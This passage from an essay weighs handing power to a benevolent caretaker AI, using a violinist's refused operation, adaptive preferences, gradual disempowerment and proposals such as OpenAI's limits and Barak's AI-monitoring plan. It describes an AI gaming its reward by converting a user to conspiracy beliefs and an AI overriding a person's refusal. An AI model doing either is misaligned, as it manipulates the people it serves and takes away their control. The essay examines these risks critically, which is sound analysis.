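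This plan is attractive because it doesn't preserve the moral mistakes of the people who build the AI. An AI that faithfully served the values of most white Americans in 1800 might have protected slavery. Programmers with opposed religions could also both accept the plan, since neither could persuade the other to build an AI that served only one faith. Yudkowsky meant the plan as a starting point, and the AI could be replaced or shut down based on people's extrapolated wishes. He also guessed that the AI should set only background rules, an idea he later developed in *Free to Optimize*. Such an AI might never take up the violinist's case.

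If the AI did try to extrapolate her wishes, the answer might depend on the order in which it imagined her learning things. She might choose the operation after a year among musicians who had lost the use of a hand and found other work they loved, but refuse it after a year among musicians who played until they died. In either case, she would know more than she does now. Different people's wishes could diverge in the same way, leaving the AI little to act on. Yudkowsky wanted it to leave options open in such cases, but the decision about her tumour can't be delayed, so leaving it open would amount to accepting her refusal.

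Suppose instead that every extrapolation ends with the violinist agreeing to the operation. The AI still doesn't have her consent, just as a man who is certain that his girlfriend will marry him still has to ask her, because his prediction doesn't commit her to anything. The AI's prediction does give it a good reason to keep talking to the violinist.

Yudkowsky thought that between human beings, someone who has heard the argument and still disagrees should have the last word, because people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too fond of meddling. Neither reason applies to a benevolent superintelligence, and he wrote that such beings need different precautions. He could reply that the AI would take account of a person's wish to decide for herself, if she would keep that wish after reflection. But her right to decide would then depend on the AI's forecast that she would keep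 it.

### Contentment that the caretaker produced

So far the AI has only had to discover what the violinist wants, but the operation would also change what she wants. At 70, as a teacher, she would be glad that the AI had ignored her wishes at 60. Her gratitude might seem to justify the operation.

The social theorist Jon Elster gave a reason to doubt this in *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter that first appeared in 1983. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. A utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the grapes from him, since he doesn't want them. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor justification for withholding them. Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people form by getting used to a restricted set of options.

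Some people never come to want what they lack, unlike Aesop's fox, who wanted the grapes before he called them sour. Martha Nussbaum met severely malnourished women in rural India who had apparently felt no anger about their condition until a government programme taught them to see it differently. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), she argued that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. People who grew up under a caretaker might similarly feel no need to govern themselves.

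Adapting isn't always a mistake. Elster opened his chapter with La Fontaine's version of the fable of the fox and the grapes, in which La Fontaine ends by asking whether the fox did better to dismiss the grapes than to complain. Nussbaum pointed out that children who want to fly like birds give up the wish and are probably better off. She used her list of central capabilities to tell good adaptations from bad ones, so anyone who follows her still has to defend the list.

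Later contentment is also weak evidence when the caretaker can produce it either way. Bayes' rule shows why:

Odds that the arrangement is good, given contentment = earlier odds × P(contentment | good) ÷ P(contentment | bad)

Suppose a good caretaker had a 95 per cent chance of making people content, and a bad one skilled at adjusting people's wants had a 90 per cent chance. Finding that people were content would then multiply the odds that the caretaker was good by only about 1.06. A hedonist will object that an arrangement can't be bad if everyone under it is truly content, but this objection assumes hedonism, and people's contentment doesn't support that assumption.

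Dax Cowart's case was similar to the violinist's. In 1973 a gas explosion in Texas burned about two thirds of his body and blinded him. He asked his doctors to let him die, but they treated him for more than a year. He later became a lawyer, married and said he was happy, but he still insisted that the doctors had been wrong to treat him against his will.

People's judgements beforehand can't settle the matter either. Yudkowsky asked whether people in the past should have a veto over the future, and noted that even most abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. The violinist may be just as wrong to dread a life of teaching.

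### AI systems that change the people they serve

Researchers have begun to measure how contact with an AI changes what people want from it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with another participant, then randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute text chat. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human.

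Most of this gap came from the people who had talked to a human stranger. About 62 per cent of them had wanted an AI beforehand, and that share fell sharply after the conversation. In the other group, about 68 per cent had already wanted an AI, and five minutes with one hardly raised that share. People apparently came to prefer the kind of partner they had just had. But in a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily personal conversations with an AI shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans. An AI that was always available would give people far more practice with AI than with one another.

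A caretaker might also change people because doing so raises its score. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate this with an AI that can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would rate the first showing at −100. It would convert him, and he would then rate each further showing at +100. An AI that adds up his ratings as he gives them gets this total for three showings:

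−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

By his original standards, the total would be −300. Carroll and colleagues also proved a more general result for simple cases with two sets of preferences and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the person would give higher ratings on average in the long run after the change, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always make the change, and a lifelong caretaker would plan very far ahead.

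The numbers alone can't show that Bob's conversion is bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems welcome. An example might be a teacher who gets a reluctant pupil to love reading.

They compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences an AI should serve when preferences change. The table applies them to the violinist.

| Whose judgement counts | What the AI does |
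| --- | --- |
| Hers at each moment, added up over her life | Operates, because 135 is more than 32 |
| Hers at the end, applied to her whole life | Has no clear answer, because she ends up approving of either life |
| Hers now, applied to her whole life | Does not operate |
| What hers would have been without the AI | Does not operate |
| Hers at each moment, but the AI may not alter how her preferences develop | Does not operate |
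| Hers at each moment, but the AI looks only one step ahead | Does not operate |
| An ideal set of preferences, such as her extrapolated ones | Depends on the extrapolation |
| Every possible version of hers, all of which must rate the AI's plan at least as highly as inaction | Does not operate |

Most of these rules protect her refusal, but they can also prevent help that people need. If a patient started out endorsing his unhealthy habits of thought, an AI therapist that served only his present preferences would encourage them. Serving present preferences can also change people for the worse. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. If an AI pushed him to become one, he would turn into someone who hated the life he had chosen. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either allows influence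 people wouldn't want or makes the AI too cautious to be much use.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, criticise the last rule in the table because doing nothing always satisfies it. They think AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so designers should limit the kind of influence. Their AI would promote well-being within several constraints, one of which caps the total conflict over time between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. An AI could reduce the violinist's conflict by helping her think about what matters to her, but also by weakening her sense of being a musician until she had no reservations about the operation. Kanwal and Tran want other constraints to rule out such manipulation, but they offer only a mathematical sketch, so nobody knows whether the constraints would work.

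### The experience machine in reverse

People who dislike the idea of a caretaker today may also be defending what they are used to. Most people say they would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine, and many philosophers have concluded that people care about living in the real world. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested that conclusion in 2010 by reversing the story. In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retold it, a stranger comes to a person's door, tells them their whole life so far has been a computer program, and offers to unplug them.

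De Brigard gave different versions to groups of 24 students. Among students told nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent chose to stay in the machine. The figure was 50 per cent among those told they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, and 87 per cent among those told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail.

If people cared about reality above all, nearly everyone should have left the machine, at least for a life in Monaco. De Brigard explains that people are attached to the life they already have, whether or not it is real. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds that fear of risk may also affect their choices. But the participants were small groups of students, and leaving the machine would also have meant leaving everyone they knew. Some may have stayed for the sake of their friends, not merely because they preferred the familiar. *Contact with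 reality* similarly argues that nobody can compare the machine with real life without knowing what relationships and duties each offers.

Dan Weijers tried to keep people's attachment to their own lives from influencing their answers by asking about a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality. According to *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, 54.5 per cent of 82 people said Boris should choose the machine, while 16 per cent of another 79 said they would plug into Nozick's original machine. Weijers changed several details at once, so his results don't show how much of the difference comes from attachment to the familiar. People may also care less about whether a stranger's life is real than about whether their own is.

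These surveys suggest that familiarity explains part of the refusal, though probably not all of it. Familiarity would also affect a vote on a caretaker. People today might reject one partly because they are used to running their own affairs, while grandchildren raised under one might vote to keep it partly because they had never known anything else.

### Rules for overriding a choice

People's judgements before and after a change can both mislead, so some philosophers have proposed rules about when anyone may override a choice. Soft paternalism would let the AI make the violinist wait a month, check her for depression and introduce her to musicians who now teach. If she still refused, it would have to accept her decision. Designers would need to limit the number of checks, since a superintelligence could always find something else she didn't know.

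Another approach is to nudge people by arranging their options so that they tend to choose well, while keeping every option open. Employers do this when they enrol staff in a pension scheme and let them opt out. The AI could book the operation and leave the violinist free to cancel it. Nudges designed by humans fail to move many people, but a superintelligence might present the operation in a way that almost nobody could resist. The violinist would then still have the right to refuse, but would probably not use it.

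People can also consent to interference in advance. Dworkin's *Paternalism* gives the example of Odysseus, who orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him when the Sirens' song makes him beg for release. The violinist might have signed a similar order at 40, telling the AI to save her life whatever she said later. Such an order works well against a temptation that will pass, but she may refuse at 60 because 20 more years of playing have changed what she values. Honouring the order would then let her younger self overrule her older self, who knows more about her own life.

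Most people will never have signed anything. Dworkin suggests asking what restrictions fully rational people would accept as a kind of insurance against their own mistakes. He thinks they would protect goods such as health, which people need whatever else they want. This argument might permit the operation, but the violinist wants her health mainly so that she can play. Dworkin also describes parents' control over a child as a bet that the child will later see they were right. If a caretaker could shape people's later opinions, their agreement would not show that it had been right.

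Dworkin adds two limits. The authorities must prove how serious and how likely the harm is, and they must use any alternative that doesn't restrict liberty, even an expensive one. A superintelligence could easily meet the first. The second would restrict it much more, because it would have to search hard for an operation that spared her hand before it considered forcing this one on her. If it found none, Dworkin's limits would still permit force.

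A rule that allowed interference to protect people's future autonomy would permit even more interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this reason for interfering to Mill, who didn't think people should be free to sell themselves into slavery. But death ends autonomy as completely as slavery does, so the same rule could justify operating on the violinist or banning dangerous climbs.

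*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) looks at the conditions in which people choose: whether they have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, can still revise their aims, and have a say in governing the systems that structure their choices. A caretaker that kept people content by making them unable to want anything else would fail this test. As long as the AI hadn't steered the violinist into refusing the operation, it would have to respect her refusal and let her die 16 years early, even knowing that she would have thanked it for operating.

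## Could people contest the arrangement or leave it?

An AI that accepts the violinist's refusal is following a rule. If it later dropped the rule, or if people came to think the rule was wrong, people would need a way to change the arrangement without the AI's agreement.

Suppose that fifty years after a handover, the widow's granddaughter thinks the AI moves old people into care homes too readily, and she wants people to make these decisions again. She would need a legal procedure for overruling the AI, people who can run the care system without it, and enough independent knowledge to convince other voters that something is wrong.

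A legal right can easily outlast the ability to use it. Members of the European Union have had an explicit right to leave since 2009. But British governments had relied on Brussels to negotiate trade deals since the 1970s, and when voters chose to leave in 2016, the civil service had very few experienced trade negotiators. Britain had lost this skill without anyone intending it, and it hired some negotiators from abroad, including its chief adviser on negotiations, a New Zealander. If an AI caretaker served the whole world, people who wanted to leave it would have no outside experts to hire.

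The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that members of a failing organisation can leave or complain, and that complaints carry more weight when leaving is a real possibility. A few people might be able to leave a caretaker even if a whole society couldn't. The Amish in the United States do without much modern technology, and a benevolent AI could let similar communities live without its help. But the Amish still rely on the surrounding country for defence and hospital care. A community that left the AI's care would still be under its power, because the AI would decide how much land the community had and whether to protect it.

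### How people could lose the power to object

The granddaughter's legal right could weaken simply because people seldom needed it. If the AI were right in 999 of every 1,000 challenges, voters might reasonably cut back the appeals process, or require challengers to first present strong evidence, which perhaps only the AI could produce.

People could also keep the right to vote but have less influence. In an essay published by Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog describes giving AIs basic political rights as one of the most promising ways to hand over power. If those rights included voting and AIs outnumbered people, people could lose every election even when they all agreed.

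People would lose the ability to run things without the AI once the generation that had done so was gone. A nurse who was 30 at the handover would be 80 by the time the granddaughter complained. If the AI had run every hospital and care home since the handover, hardly anyone under 70 would have done the work without it. Competition could speed this up, because an organisation that insisted on human staff would do worse than its rivals. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, posting as roon, who thinks organisations have long succeeded by embracing the machine future and end up giving more of themselves to it, whatever they set out to do.

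People might not notice that they were losing the understanding they needed. The granddaughter would probably get her figures on care homes from the AI and ask it to explain them. Even if the AI answered truthfully, she might not know what to ask. If no 82-year-old had lived alone in her lifetime, it might never occur to her that one could.

She would also have to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, suggests that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, or working out what makes philosophical reasoning good. He thinks that without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades, at least one of the risks that don't involve an AI takeover will probably remain unacceptably high.

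### When institutions stop needing people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave a general account of such losses in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Their argument can be put in steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people direct them, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy.
2. They also serve people because they need them. States need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers, and cultures need people to pass them on.
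3. As AI takes over these roles, institutions need people less.
4. People then have less to bargain with, because a strike or a refusal to fight no longer stops anything.
5. A loss in one area makes the others harder to correct. Companies that no longer need workers, for example, can use their wealth to influence the government.
6. So people could permanently lose their influence without any AI trying to seize power.

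Oil-rich states are a partial test of this argument, because a government funded by oil depends less on taxpayers. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over much longer periods, reported in 2011 that oil did not generally make them more autocratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. So a government can stay accountable after it stops depending on people's taxes, at least if its institutions are already strong. But Norway still needs human officials, police and soldiers, which a fully automated state would not.

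One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people with loyal AI advisers would foresee the problem. That would help with problems caused by ignorance, but less with those caused by competition. A company might know exactly what automation would lead to and still go bankrupt if it alone kept its human staff. Advisers would have to help companies and governments agree on limits and enforce them, and the advisers might be good at this.

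People could also own the AI systems and live off the proceeds, as many pensioners live off shares today. However, owners rely on the state to protect their property, and this state would no longer need them. Governments already spend heavily on pensioners whose work they don't need, which gives some support to the more hopeful view. But pensioners vote, and most younger voters expect to be old one day.

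A caretaker AI has a simpler reason to keep serving people, which is that it cares about them. If its goodwill is certain, the argument gives no reason to expect neglect. But once institutions no longer needed people, only that goodwill would keep them serving people. The AI would then decide how much the granddaughter's complaint counted, and Pettit would call that domination.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

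Altman and Brockman also warn that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). OpenAI gives human empowerment as its reason both for continuing to build AI and for limiting how far AI surpasses people.

The statement of 30 November 2026 proposes two principles. The first would limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limit could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The second would require developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

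To track progress, OpenAI favours perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how badly a text surprises a model that is predicting it one token at a time:

Surprise at a token = −log₂(probability the model gave to that token)

Perplexity = 2^(average surprise)

If a model gives each correct token a probability of 1/8, its average surprise is 3 bits and its perplexity is 8. A better model that gives each one a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4.

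Next-token prediction is convenient for comparing two models on the same text, but it is a poor way to compare a model with people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at it than even small language models, which nobody considered superintelligent. A limit on AI "relative to people" would therefore need other tests, such as whether experts could find the mistakes in a model's plans.

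Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since Constantin also reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September and says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But the limit would rise whenever safeguards improved, so it depends on who judges the safeguards, and OpenAI hasn't said who would.

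The first threshold may also be close. In September, *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called the lack of monitorability in OpenAI's Astra model alarming. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company would hold back further scaling as needed but couldn't solve the problem alone, and that enforcement would need international coordination.

Even a well-enforced limit would help people understand AI more than it would help them manage without it. A system only slightly cleverer than people could still run every care home for fifty years, and by then the granddaughter might understand its decisions but would be unable to find a human nurse.

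### Keeping people in charge of institutions

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, is more concerned with who is in charge. In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, he attacked what he called the "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will inevitably take over running companies and governments. He said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. In November he published a version of the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus*, noting that the views were his own.

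Ball's evidence came mostly from the job market. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his argument that people who held the consensus view five or ten years ago, if told what today's AI could do, would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is a fair point about speed but weaker evidence about where things will end up, because companies can take years to reorganise around a technology, and people can keep their jobs while losing their say in important decisions.

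He admitted that he might be wrong. He thought that if companies run by AI began to beat human ones, people might have to give up many of liberalism's basic principles. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to have a similar effect. Ball wants people to use AI to expand their own abilities, but a company that did this would still have to compete with rivals that let the AI decide.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants to prevent that competition by stopping developers from building the rivals. In *Keep The Future Human* (2025), he argued that governments should "close the gates" to superintelligence and to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. People would keep powerful AI tools, such as a program that excels at designing drugs but does nothing else. His proposals include tracking the computing power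 that AI developers use, making the developers of AGI strictly liable for harm, and requiring stricter safety standards for riskier systems.

Under this plan the granddaughter would complain to a human manager, who could stop using the software. People might still forget how to work without their tools, as sailors forgot how to steer by the stars, but they could give up one tool without losing all the others. They would go without anything only a superintelligence could provide, and some would die of diseases it could have cured.

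### A slower transfer

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, wants people to take longer to build superintelligence. Its *AI 2040* is a scenario the group recommends rather than predicts. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The group says it would have arrived in 2030 without that agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the group's view that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough to be ready. The plan therefore phases in a transfer of authority rather than ruling one out.

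Its main safeguards are meant to prevent anyone from getting there alone or in secret. All AI research becomes public, so each country can see what the others are doing and enforce the rules. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The great powers also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", a phrase adapted from nuclear deterrence. Presumably, each side could destroy the other's AI hardware, so neither would gain by breaking the agreement.

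The AI Futures Project wants these safeguards even if alignment succeeds. Otherwise, it warns, a tiny group could control the world's only superintelligences for some months, and some of the options those systems offered would amount to taking over the world. In their introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) sum up the plan's aims as solving alignment, spreading power widely and keeping things reversible.

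Public research would help people understand what they were agreeing to, and a choice of developers would let them switch from one to another. The threat to destroy the hardware is a cruder protection. It might stop a government from cheating in 2035, but decades after a transfer of authority, the same computers might be running the water supply and the hospitals, and people could hardly destroy them over a dispute about care homes.

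### Mowshowitz's challenge

Mowshowitz thinks every alternative to handover, except not building superintelligence, is worse or unstable. In December 2026 he asked for a better plan. He thinks the companies know how unwelcome handover is but offer only vague talk of democracy instead.

The most developed answer Mowshowitz discusses comes from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to keep control by using AI to monitor AI. Aligned systems would have to stay more capable than misaligned ones and use that advantage to keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak grants that people will lose control on the present path. His plan requires a cap on the speed of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or impose one. Mowshowitz thought it an excellent post of its kind, but took it as further evidence that there is no plan.

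*AI 2040* does describe a way to impose such a cap, through an agreement between governments that can inspect one another's research. Mowshowitz could object that the agreement might collapse, a risk covered in the scenario's supplement, *Deal Decline*, but a ban on building superintelligence might collapse too. The ban would have to last for fifty years and longer, while chips improved and researchers learned to do more with fewer of them. Any government that could enforce a permanent ban could probably enforce a slowdown too, so Mowshowitz's exemption seems too generous.

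Some of the people building AI might welcome enforcement. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Teslo says that some people in San Francisco want an external force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own.

An arrangement should be stable enough that competition doesn't push people out of power when they want to keep it. But people can only correct an arrangement they can overturn, so a perfectly stable one would fail the granddaughter completely. Handing power to an unlimited AI may well be the most stable option, and for her that would be a reason against it.

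### After fifty years of good care

None of these proposals describes daily life half a century later, so the table involves a lot of guesswork. It assumes that each plan worked as intended and that people were well looked after throughout.

| Arrangement | What people could still refuse | What refusing would cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A caretaker with unlimited power | Whatever it allowed them to refuse | Little if it agreed; otherwise they couldn't refuse |
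| OpenAI's evolving limits | More capable AI, and decisions they still understood | Slower progress, and years of retraining to take back work AI had been doing |
| Aguirre's tools | Any one tool | The benefits of that tool, on top of everything superintelligence might have offered |
| The AI Futures Project's plan | Nearly everything before the transfer; afterwards, only the steps that were still reversible | Delay before the transfer; afterwards, possibly the loss of services that depended on AI |

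Aguirre's plan best protects people's ability to contest the arrangement or leave it, but every year they miss out on cures and wealth that an unlimited caretaker could provide. With an unlimited caretaker, people don't have to give up those benefits, but if they later want to refuse something, they may be unable to, whatever they are willing to sacrifice.

A caretaker could try to keep it easy for people to leave. Carpenters in Japan customarily rebuild the Ise Grand Shrine every twenty years, which gives each generation a chance to learn from the last. People could similarly run their hospitals without the AI for one month a year, so that the granddaughter would have nurses to call on if she left.

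But suppose the AI's hospitals saved 1,200 people a year whom human staff would have lost. The practice month would then cause about 100 extra deaths a year, or 5,000 over fifty years. An AI that cared only about welfare, and was certain of its own goodwill, would see no benefit to weigh against those deaths unless the practice itself did people good. It would have a strong reason to end the practice, and the patients' families would probably agree. People who couldn't be certain of the AI's goodwill might still want the practice as insurance. They would have to insist on it before the handover and again every year, even after the AI truthfully told them how many deaths the practice would cause.
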